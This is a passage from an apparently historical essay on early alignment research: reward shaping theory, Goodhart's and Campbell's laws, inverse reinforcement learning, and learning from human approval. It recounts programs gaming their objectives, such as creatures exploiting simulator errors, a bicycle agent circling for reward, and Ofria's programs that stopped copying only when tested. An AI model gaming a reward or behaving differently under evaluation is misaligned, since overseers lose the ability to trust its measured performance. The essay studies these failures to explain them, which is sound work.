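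He also guarded against easy ways to score in his other formulas. For swimming, he used the greatest distance from the starting point, which favoured straight swimming over circling. He also gave more weight to speed near the end of the test, so that a single push at the start would not win.

The towers obeyed the simulated laws of physics, but some swimmers exploited errors in the simulator. It approximated motion in small time steps, and for fast movements the errors could add up. By quickly twitching small body parts, these swimmers used the errors to push themselves through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. The formula was adequate in these cases, but Sims had to correct the simulated physics.

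Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, more than once had to correct the formula he used to reward jumping. He first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, which sometimes produced tall towers that stood still. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold, and he saw why only when he watched the creatures. They were long poles with a heavy block on top, and they tipped over head first so that the foot swung up into the air.

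In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored higher when they put less stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Almost at once they scored nearly perfectly, even with heavy bombers, by applying a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero, which the simulator treated as no stress.

Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying computer programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster so that he could study another effect. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. After a while the rates in the main population rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and evolution had favoured programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, which helped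 only in part. Certain tasks sped up copying, and a program that performed them at random half of the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

All these programs did well on their tests, but Ofria's programs behaved differently once the test was over. So if a test has shaped a program, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how the program will behave elsewhere.

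### A bicycle that rode in circles

Designers of learning programs often add a reward for progress, because success is too rare to learn from. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program by trial and error to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). A program that still falls off after a few metres will almost never get there by accident, so it would learn almost nothing from a reward given only for arriving.

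Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for getting closer to its goal. As *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts, it learned to ride in circles and collect this reward indefinitely without completing the task.

Suppose the program riding the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, which can only be earned once. Riding in a circle 40 metres across takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back on each lap, so 26 laps earn 1,040 points, and the program can keep going. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing. The finished system did reach its goal. It used two separate neural networks, one of which kept the bicycle upright.

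In their textbook on this kind of learning, published the same year, Sutton and Barto advised against rewarding subgoals at all, since a program may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes the passage. The advice is sound, but under it a program that cannot yet ride the bicycle would get no reward to learn from.

### A bonus that cancels out

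In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which reward bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. Adding such bonuses is called *shaping*, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of training animals in small steps.

The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns, in addition to the original reward, the bonus

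F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the same number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program starts in *s*₀ and goes through *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. Its bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Multiplying out the second bracket gives γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), and its last term cancels the first term of the bracket before. The third bracket cancels the γ²Φ(*s*₂) left over from the second, and so on down the line, like the sections of a folding telescope. After *n* moves only two terms remain:

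γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the program runs forever, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term as long as the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the program started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. This holds even if chance affects the outcome, because the sum is the same for every possible run and therefore for the average.

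A loop of three rooms shows the difference between a naive bonus and a potential-based one. A robot can go from room A to B, from B to C, and from C either back to A or out through a door. Leaving through the door earns 10 points and ends the task. Room C is nearest to the door and A is farthest. The naive bonus gives 5 points for every move towards the door and subtracts nothing for going back. The potential-based bonus uses potentials of 0 for A, 5 for B, 10 for C and 0 for the end of the task, with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

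| Move | Original reward | Naive bonus | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| C to the door | 10 | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

Without the bonus, a robot that starts in A and heads for the door earns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, while one that circles for ever earns nothing. With the naive bonus, heading for the door earns 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 15 = 21.65. Each lap earns 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 and counts 0.9³ = 0.729 times as much as the lap before. Circling for ever therefore earns 9.5 ÷ (1 − 0.729), or about 35, so the robot earns the most by never leaving.

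With the bonus from potentials, a lap earns 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. Heading for the door earns 4.5 + 3.6 + 0.81 × (10 − 10) = 8.1, the same as without a bonus. From room B, where the potential is 5, both totals fall by 5. Heading for the door then earns 4 instead of 9, and circling earns −5 instead of 0, so heading for the door still earns 9 points more.

The bonus helps because the robot gets 4.5 points for its first correct move. Without the bonus, it would learn nothing until it reached the door. The ideal potential of a state is the most that the robot can earn from there, which is 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. With these potentials, each correct move earns 0 and going back from C to A earns −2.71, so the robot doesn't need to look ahead. But a designer would have to solve the task to know these potentials.

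Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, any other change to the reward may alter which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result and described all the changes that leave the best policies the same in a given task. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Evan Porteus with a similar theorem as early as 1975.

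The 1999 paper easily meets the conditions for early alignment research, because it proves a result about how people can state an objective. But the theorem takes the original reward as given. The hospital robot earned points for carrying parcels past a scanner, and if going back and forth was its best policy before, it still is with this bonus, which may only help the robot discover it sooner. The theorem also applies only to the best policy, and a program that stops learning early may end up with a different one.

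Many later designers used reward shaping without the guarantee. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found that 13 used reward shaping, such as penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that such rewards, combined with rewards for safety, can produce a car that persistently follows another at low speed. It still describes shaping as effective, and reward design as an open problem.

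### The same failure among people

The management scholar Steven Kerr published the best-known account of how organisations make this mistake, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1975). He noted, for example, that universities hope for good teaching but reward research. According to Talking About Organizations' *Reward Systems*, Kerr found in politics, war, business and public services that organisations too often fail to reward what they say they want. Kerr (1995), an updated version of the paper, opens by claiming that most organisms find out what earns rewards and then do it, "or at least pretend to", often to the near exclusion of everything else.

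In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities rely on it for control. Governments hoped to manage the economy through stable relations, such as the one between the amount of money in circulation and interest rates. But these relations depended on the habits of banks and borrowers, which change in response to a new policy.

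In 1976 Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more officials rely on a statistic to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. His examples included children who were taught the answers to test questions and police who recorded crimes as less serious than they were.

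Lehman and colleagues cite Campbell's and Goodhart's laws as the human counterpart of what happens in digital evolution. Goodhart's point fits Sims's towers well. Among creatures that nobody has selected for speed, those that cover more ground may well be better at walking. Selection for speed breaks that connection because it also favours any other way to cover ground. Campbell's police resemble H59, since both altered the records others used to judge them. Kerr's professors are more like the bicycle, which did what was rewarded.

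People can also profit from a loop like the bicycle's. If an employer pays staff £10 for every kilogram they lose and charges nothing for weight they regain, an employee can earn more by losing and regaining the same 5 kilograms each year than by losing them once. Charging £10 for each kilogram regained would remove the profit, just as a penalty for riding away from the goal does for the bicycle.

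People differ from these programs in their motives, because they usually know what the rule was for. A police officer who misrecords a crime knows that the figure is false, and a professor who neglects teaching knows that the university wants it done. Nothing suggests that Sims's creatures or the bicycle program represented their makers' purpose, so Kerr's word "pretend" does not apply to them. The towers arose through random variation, and they were kept because they scored well under the formula.

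This difference works in people's favour too. A professor may teach well out of pride or concern for students, even if only research leads to promotion. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected to Kerr that organisations often serve two contradictory goals at once. A police department, for instance, may need its officers to do something like social work as well as police work. They argued that under some conditions a sophisticated organisation has to reward one thing while hoping for another.

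Their argument is plausible for people, but it requires something besides the reward to push them towards the second goal. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the later accounting research for ignoring such influences and treating measurement and pay as enough to get the behaviour an employer wants. For Sims's creatures, the score really was the only influence apart from the limits of the simulated world, so anything he hoped for but did not score had no effect on which creatures survived. Kerr's warning therefore applies more strictly to such machines than to the employees he wrote about, but remedies such as professional pride do not apply to them.

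### Why researchers called these cases bugs

The people who ran into these failures rarely presented them as findings. Lenat gives H59 one paragraph near the end of a long list of results and introduces it as an example of strange "bugs". Ng and colleagues use the same word for the failures that their theorem explains, and they and Lenat both put it in quotation marks. In 1994 Sims wrote that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any error that gave them free energy, and he called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. His web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, presents the results as "bloopers", outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

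Lehman and colleagues give several reasons for this attitude. An exploit usually prevents an experiment from answering its intended question, so researchers fix the fault and start again. Surprise is also subjective and has no natural place in a scientific paper. The stories circulated by word of mouth instead, and served as comic relief in talks. When the group asked for them on mailing lists, it received 90 submissions. It published a selection of the best, so the collection shows that such cases were widespread but not how often they occur.

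The low stakes must also have mattered, since nobody had much reason to write a general theory of a fault that was so easy to fix. Wiener had worried about machines that act irrevocably before anyone can step in, but Lenat could read through the night's results in the morning, and Sims could watch a creature fall over and run the simulation again. A repair took a few lines of code, and the program then usually did what its maker wanted.

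The cases would also have been hard to recognize as related, because they were described in different terms. The score was called Worth in Lenat's program, fitness in Sims's and reward in the bicycle experiment. Kerr wrote about incentives, Goodhart about monetary targets and Campbell about social indicators, in publications that few programmers would have read.

Some of the failures were bugs. The collision code that threw creatures into the air did not do what its programmer intended, and correcting it solved the problem. Calling the towers and the circling bicycle bugs is misleading, because in both cases the code calculated the score exactly as its author had written it, so there was no coding mistake to find.

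A few people drew general lessons before 2010. Ng and colleagues replaced a series of separate repairs with a theorem. The overflow exploit in Feldt's braking work led to theories about using evolution to find faults in software. Sutton and Barto's advice against rewarding subgoals applied to any task. Russell and Norvig's textbook gave an equally general rule, that designers should measure what they want to achieve in the environment, not how they think the machine should behave. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* quotes this rule.

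That rule would have kept the bicycle from circling, because getting closer to the goal was only a means of reaching it. It would not have prevented Sims's towers, because he wanted creatures that moved across the ground and he measured how fast they did so. He realized what he had left out only when he saw one fall over.

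## Learning what people want from what they do

Sims could see that a toppling tower was not walking, but his formula did not distinguish toppling from walking. People often find it easier to demonstrate what they want, or to recognise it, than to write it down. From the 1960s on, researchers in several fields tried to infer from people's behaviour an objective that a machine could use.

### Kalman's inverse problem

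Control engineers usually start with a cost function, such as fuel used or distance from a target, and find the controller that minimises it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Rudolf Kalman (1964) studied the reverse problem, taking a controller as given and looking for every cost function that it minimises. Engineers now call this *inverse optimal control*.

The gun that corrects a share *k* of its error each second is a simple example of the problem. Suppose each second adds a penalty of *q* times the square of the error, plus the square of the correction. A high *q* means accuracy matters more than effort. If the target stands still, correcting a share *k* minimizes the total penalty when *q* = *k*²/(1 − *k*), so anyone who has measured *k* can calculate *q*.

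| Share corrected (*k*) | Value of *q* that makes it optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | None |

The gun with *k* = 1.5 settles on its target, but no positive *q* explains its behavior. It overshoots by half the original error, while the gun with *k* = 0.5 falls short by the same amount with a correction only a third as large.

Kalman proved a general test for linear systems with one control signal. A stable controller minimizes some quadratic objective if and only if its *return difference* has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's parts, so a controller passes the test if its feedback never makes these effects worse.

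The result depends on which cost functions one allows. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system whose feedback depends only on its present state is optimal for some cost function, if that function may also include the product of state and control. For the overshooting gun, one such function is (correction − 1.5 × error)². The gun always keeps this at zero because its correction is always 1.5 times the error, so the formula only restates what the gun does. In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, Casti (1980) derived the conditions under which two different criteria lead to the same controller. Anyone who infers an objective from behaviour has to limit the possible formulas in advance, because otherwise a formula can be found that makes any behaviour optimal.

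### Asking people about gambles

Unlike Kalman, who was analysing equipment, decision analysts wanted to learn what people value, and they did this by asking them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* became a standard guide to *utility elicitation*, in which an analyst works out a person's utility function from answers to simple questions.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how a head nurse weighs two effects of the hospital's delivery robot. Urgent drugs may take 5 to 25 minutes to arrive, and the robot may wake 0 to 10 patients a night. The analyst gives a 5-minute delivery a utility of 1 and a 25-minute delivery 0, offers a coin toss between them, and asks which certain time would be just as good. The nurse says 18 minutes. This is slower than the toss's average of 15 minutes, so she would give up some speed to avoid the risk of a very late drug.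 The toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so 18 minutes also gets 0.5. She finds 13 minutes as good as a toss between 5 and 18, which gives 13 minutes a utility of 0.75. Suppose her answers about sleep show that each additional patient woken is equally bad. If waking no one has a utility of 1 and waking ten has 0, then waking one has 0.9 and waking five has 0.5.

The analyst still has to put the two scales together. He describes a night with 5-minute deliveries and 10 woken patients, and offers a gamble between the best possible night and the worst. The nurse has no preference when the gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of the best night, so speed gets a weight of 0.6. The same question about a night with 25-minute deliveries and nobody woken gives sleep a weight of 0.4. If the nurse's view of each effect does not depend on the level of the other, and the weights add up to 1 as they do here,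 her utility function is

utility = 0.6 × (utility of the delivery time) + 0.4 × (utility of the number woken)

When the weights do not add up to 1, Keeney and Raiffa use a formula with an extra term for how the two effects interact.

The robot can choose between a direct route that takes 13 minutes and wakes five patients and a detour that takes 18 minutes and wakes one. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for patients' sleep, the direct route scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65 and the detour scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, so the robot takes the detour. If a slightly different answer about the imaginary night had set the weights at 0.65 and 0.35, the direct route would have won by 0.66 to 0.64, and the robot would take it every night.

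Analysts guard against this by checking the answers against each other. If the nurse gives 22 minutes a utility of 0.25, a coin toss between 13 and 22 minutes should be as good to her as 18 minutes. If she says 16 instead, the analyst shows her the conflict and she thinks again. The interview therefore helps people decide what they want, which partly answers Minsky's objection that they do not know. But the interview takes many questions even for two effects, and it covers only the effects that somebody thought to ask about.

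### Inverse reinforcement learning

In 1998 Stuart Russell proposed learning what people want from their behaviour instead of interviewing them. His short paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* gave the name *inverse reinforcement learning* to the problem of finding the reward that someone's behaviour maximises, given a record of the behaviour and a model of the surroundings. Biologists could use a solution to test theories about animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly, and a machine could use it to learn a task from a teacher. It could also help a designer who knows what matters in a task but not how much each thing counts.

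Two studies in Russell's reference list illustrate the first use. In 1981 physiologists found that horses choose speeds that save energy. Ten years later, another study found that horses change from a trot to a gallop when the force on their legs reaches a certain level, even though trotting would still take less energy. When the horses carried weights, they changed at a lower speed but at about the same force. Ordinary trotting was consistent with both saving energy and limiting force on the legs, so the researchers had to change the conditions to tell the two objectives apart. Russell also cited Keeney and Raiffa, as well as economists who had estimated people's and firms' aims from their decisions. He did not cite Kalman.

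Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Let *a*₁ be the action that the policy takes in each state, and *a* any other action. Let P₁ and Pₐ be tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under these actions, R the list of rewards for the states, and I the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every *a*, no entry of the following list is negative:

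(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

The last part, (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, gives the value of each state to someone who keeps following the policy. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the average value of the next state after *a*₁ with its average value after *a*. The condition therefore requires that a single departure from the policy never leads, on average, to a better state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition in a few lines from the definition of an optimal policy.

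If the reward is zero everywhere, every entry in the list is zero and the condition holds. Every policy is then optimal, so a zero reward fits whatever a demonstrator does. Many other rewards fit too.

Suppose a hospital porter can be in the corridor or on the ward, and at each step can go to either place or stay there. The porter always heads for the ward and then stays. Let the rewards for being in the two places be *c* and *w*, with γ = 0.9. Staying on the ward for ever is worth *w* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*w*, and starting in the corridor is worth *c* + 0.9 × 10*w* = *c* + 9*w*. The porter's policy is optimal if the ward is worth at least as much as the corridor:

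10*w* ≥ *c* + 9*w*, or *w* ≥ *c*

An observer who watches the porter for a year learns only this inequality. Rewards of 0 and 0 satisfy it, as do 0 and 1, −1 and 1, and 99 and 100.

Ng and Russell chose among the remaining rewards by looking for one that made the demonstrator's actions clearly better than the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they maximised the gap in value between the chosen action and the next best, summed over the states. They also capped the rewards' size, since otherwise the gap could grow without limit, and subtracted a penalty for large rewards to favour simple solutions.

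In the porter's case, the gap is 0.9 × (*w* − *c*) in each of the two states. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is *c* = −1 and *w* = 1. The penalty is the total size of the rewards multiplied by λ, a number the designer chooses. The penalty doesn't change the best choice when λ is below 1.8, but above 1.8 it makes both rewards zero, which is the useless solution again. The penalty is more helpful with many states, where a suitable λ can set most of the rewards to zero and leave a few important ones.

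The choice of reward can matter a great deal when the situation changes. Suppose a locked door will keep a robot in the corridor for ten steps before it can reach the ward, and it can instead go to a charger with a reward of 0. If the rewards are −1 for the corridor and 1 for the ward, waiting is worth about −3 (−6.5 from the corridor plus 3.5 from the ward), so the robot goes to the charger. If they are 0 and 1, waiting is worth about 3.5, so the robot waits. The porter's behaviour fits both sets of rewards perfectly, so it doesn't show which one the hospital would prefer.

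Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The locked door example shows that a reward transfers well only if it is the right one. A year earlier, Ng had helped prove that certain shaping bonuses never change the best policy, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour in one setting whether a reward contains them.

The paper presents three algorithms. The first handles a finite list of states with a separate reward for each. The second handles infinitely many states by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, as Samuel had when scoring checkers positions. Both need the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning what the demonstrator would do in every state. The third needs only a set of recorded runs, which is more realistic. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same point with road traffic, where there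 are recordings of cars but no list of what each driver would do in every situation. Ng and Russell tested the algorithms only on simple problems.

### Driving lessons

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng observed that they could both drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Such a reward has to weigh a safe distance, a reasonable speed, a preferred lane and much else against one another, and engineers who set these weights by hand usually adjusted them until the behaviour looked right. Abbeel and Ng's method does not require identifying the correct weights.

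They assumed that the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. A policy's total reward then depends only on its *feature expectations*, which measure how much of each feature it produces over time, with later steps counting for less. If the learned policy's feature expectations are close to the driver's, its total reward is close too, whatever the weights are. More exactly, if the distance between the two sets of feature expectations is at most ε, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the total rewards differ by at most ε.

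The program works in rounds:

1. It starts with a random policy.
2. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
3. If this margin is at most ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it works out the best policy for these weights, adds it to the collection and returns to step 2.

When the program stops, for any choice of weights, at least one policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. A person can then examine the policies and pick one. The program can also mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average features match the demonstrator's.

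Abbeel and Ng proved that the program stops after a limited number of rounds, and calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, a permitted loss of a tenth of the highest possible total and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 19,000. But on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, a few demonstrations brought the program close to the expert's performance. A program that copied the expert's moves needed many more, because it moved at random whenever it reached a square where it had not seen the expert.

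For the driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could use three lanes or the verge on either side. The program ran for 30 rounds, and a person then inspected the policies and picked one. The table shows the results for three of the styles.

| Style | Demonstrator's collisions | Program's collisions | Weight for collisions |
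|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.23 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.01 |

The collision figures are feature expectations, scaled so that 1 would mean a collision at every moment. The program broadly reproduced all five styles. It learned to hit cars as readily as to avoid them, so the method helps specify values, but the demonstrator alone chooses the goal.

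In the third style, the driver ignored other cars, so the true weight for collisions was presumably zero. The program instead learned a small positive weight, which made collisions slightly desirable. This did little harm because the program still drove in much the same way as the driver. Abbeel and Ng said that their method may never recover the driver's real reward. They guarantee performance only in the setting where the demonstrations took place. Anyone using the weights elsewhere would have the same problem as the hospital with the locked door.

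The guarantee also depends on the list of features. Suppose the hospital's engineers list only deliveries and minutes of driving, and a careful porter demonstrates 30 deliveries in 200 minutes. A robot that makes 30 deliveries in 200 minutes matches the porter on both features, even if it knocks over a drip stand on every trip. The engineers no longer have to decide how bad a collision is, but they still have to include collisions in the list. Abbeel and Ng showed that leaving out something small weakens the guarantee only slightly, but this result doesn't help if the missing feature is important. They listed choosing features automatically as an open problem.

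*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) applied a similar approach to a robotic car. The program learned from a few demonstrations how to weigh the different criteria for choosing a path through a car park.

### Demonstrators who are not perfect

Real drivers take wrong turnings. If a program assumes that each action is the best available, a single wrong turning can rule out the driver's true reward and leave only rewards that make the mistake look sensible. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this assumption with a weaker one, that better routes are more likely. In the simplest case, where each action has a certain result, the probability of a route is proportional to

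*e*^(total reward of the route)

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose each minute of driving has a reward of −1, and three routes to the station take 10, 11 and 14 minutes. The model gives them probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 per cent, so a driver who sometimes takes the second route does not contradict it. If each minute has a reward of only −0.5, the probabilities are 57, 35 and 8 per cent. The program adjusts the weights to make the recorded routes as likely as possible. At that point, the model's average features equal those of the drivers, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

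Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes would match the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with *maximum entropy*, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages permit, adding no further assumption about the driver. They tried the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxis in Pittsburgh, using features such as the type of road and the number of lanes. The model could recommend routes that used some of the taxi drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. It could also predict a driver's destination from only part of a journey.

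The size of the weights is now ambiguous. A reward of −0.5 per minute instead of −1 could describe a driver who cares less about time, or one who cares just as much but makes more mistakes. The difference matters for estimating how much the driver would pay to save a minute, though not for predicting what taxi drivers will do. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) follow the method's central assumption with the question "Is this reasonable?"

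In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published another way to allow for error. Their program gives every candidate reward a probability and updates it after each observed action. The designers must also choose a number for how far to trust the demonstrator. The lower it is, the less each action shifts the probabilities, and the longer several rewards stay plausible. The probabilities show how much uncertainty remains, whereas Ng and Russell's procedure ends with a single reward.

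### Programs trained by approval

A person can demonstrate a task only if they can do it. But many people who cannot fly a helicopter can tell whether one is flying well, and a few researchers before 2010 built programs that learned from such judgements.

The most public of them was Cobot, a program at AT&T Labs that joined LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where many users had known each other for years. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let Cobot act on its own initiative every few minutes. It could stay silent or choose among eight other actions, such as introducing two users, bringing up sport or politics, or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people declare that they share some feeling. Users could reward or punish it with commands, and it also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment.

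The researchers had to decide whose approval counted. If Cobot had added up all the feedback, a few enthusiasts would have controlled its behaviour. Instead, it learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies for the people in the room. This gave a working program a way to combine the wishes of people who disagree. It limited the influence of keen users, but nobody was asked whether this was fair.

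From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most people soon lost interest, with 218 of them giving 20 responses or fewer, and for most users Cobot learned no clear preference. User M gave feedback 594 times and evidently loved roll calls, which made up 99 per cent of the actions in the policy for M. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but remarks on the mood of the room made up 38 per cent of the actions in the policy for S, compared with the 11 per cent expected by chance. When either of them came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's tastes. Cobot also learned that User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

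Meanwhile, Cobot's average reward went down, which in most experiments of this kind would mean the program was failing. Isbell and colleagues found that M and S gave less feedback as Cobot came to behave as they wished, apparently because satisfied people see no need to keep giving it. They also thought that users grew bored with jokes they had once enjoyed, so Cobot was learning preferences that changed. Satisfaction explains the drop well for M and S, but the other users could also have disliked what Cobot did and stopped bothering to say so. Both would produce the same silence, and the researchers did not report asking these users which it was.

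Cobot treated approval as an ordinary reward. Peter Stone, who had worked on Cobot, and W. Bradley Knox argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that this was a mistake, because a trainer who praises a move has usually already considered where it leads. Their system, TAMER, therefore learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction, without adding up future approval. A bicycle program trained this way would gain nothing by circling back for more praise, unless the trainer approved of each move in the circle.

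People take a moment to react, so when a program acts several times a second, their feedback may be about an earlier action. In one of the two tests, Knox and Stone assumed that a key press was a response to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the program acts every 0.15 seconds, the latest action gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

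Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, in which the player fits falling blocks into complete lines. They watched the screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. Knox and Stone's instructions allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real experiment. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. The table compares TAMER's result with those of programs that learned from the game's score.

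| Method | Lines cleared in the third game | Best average | Games needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, with human trainers | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| A program that learned the value of moves | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| A genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the others, but policy iteration and the genetic algorithm eventually reached far higher levels. Most trainers gave up by the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve it further. In the other test, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. TAMER beat a well-tuned ordinary learning program for the first five attempts, and then the two were about equal. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

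These results show that ordinary people can teach a goal by pressing two keys. But in both tests, the researchers had told the trainers what to aim for and could measure success exactly. The experiments did not test whether approval can convey a goal that nobody has managed to write down, which would be its main advantage over a formula. Trainers can also approve only of what they can see. Knox and Stone mentioned tasks with some hidden behaviour or delayed results as a problem for future work.

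### Mistakes, habits and wants

All these methods infer an objective from people's behavior, but people often act against their own wishes. A man who smokes may wish he didn't. If a program assumes that he acts in his own interest, it will infer that he values cigarettes above his health, and it may buy him more.

More observation does not remove this problem. The porter who always goes to the ward may prefer the ward and be very good at getting what he wants, or he may prefer the corridor and be hopeless at getting there. The second explanation is implausible only because of what we already know about people. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says that inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption about how the two are related. The paths of the sound-guided torpedoes of 1943 were ambiguous in a similar way.

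Researchers knew early on that the usual assumption, that people act optimally, was doubtful. The title of one economics paper that Russell cited in 1998 is a question about whether people behave according to the principle behind optimal policies. Herbert Simon had argued in 1956 that they mostly do not. If someone takes the first acceptable flat they find, a program that assumes people maximise will infer that they prefer it to every other flat in the city, including better ones. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named imperfect behaviour as an important problem for later work.

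The methods based on probability, such as those of Ziebart and of Ramachandran, were the most developed reply by 2010. They work well if mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, but habitual ones do not. Suppose that porters take the lobby on 70 per cent of trips purely out of habit, although it takes a minute longer than the service corridor. If Ziebart's model has learned from other trips that each minute has a reward of −1, it can fit this behaviour only by giving the lobby a bonus of about 1.85. A robot that plans with these rewards will then choose the slower lobby route, although the lobby has no real benefit.

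A program can avoid this error if it knows about the habit, or if someone tells it which features are good and which are bad. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire showed in 2007 that a program with the second kind of information can sometimes do better than its demonstrator on every possible set of weights. This suits tasks such as driving, where people agree that collisions are bad, but it is less useful where people disagree about which features are good or bad.

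Another remedy is to ask people directly, since the smoker can tell an analyst that he wants to stop. But answers have their own biases. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that many people reversed their choice between two medical programmes when the description changed from lives saved to lives lost, though the numbers were the same. Keeney and Raiffa's checks can reveal such a conflict, but the person has to resolve it, because the analyst cannot calculate which answer was the real one.

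Approval offers a further correction, because people can reject behaviour that they would have demonstrated themselves. A porter who habitually wastes a minute in the lobby without noticing may still disapprove when a robot does the same. Abbeel and Ng's method also allows for this, since in its final step a person looks through the policies and picks one. None of these sources is reliable alone, but they tend to go wrong in different ways, so combining them would have been a sensible next step. Knox and Stone thought the ideal system might combine feedback with demonstrations and advice.

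### Better robots and the question of control

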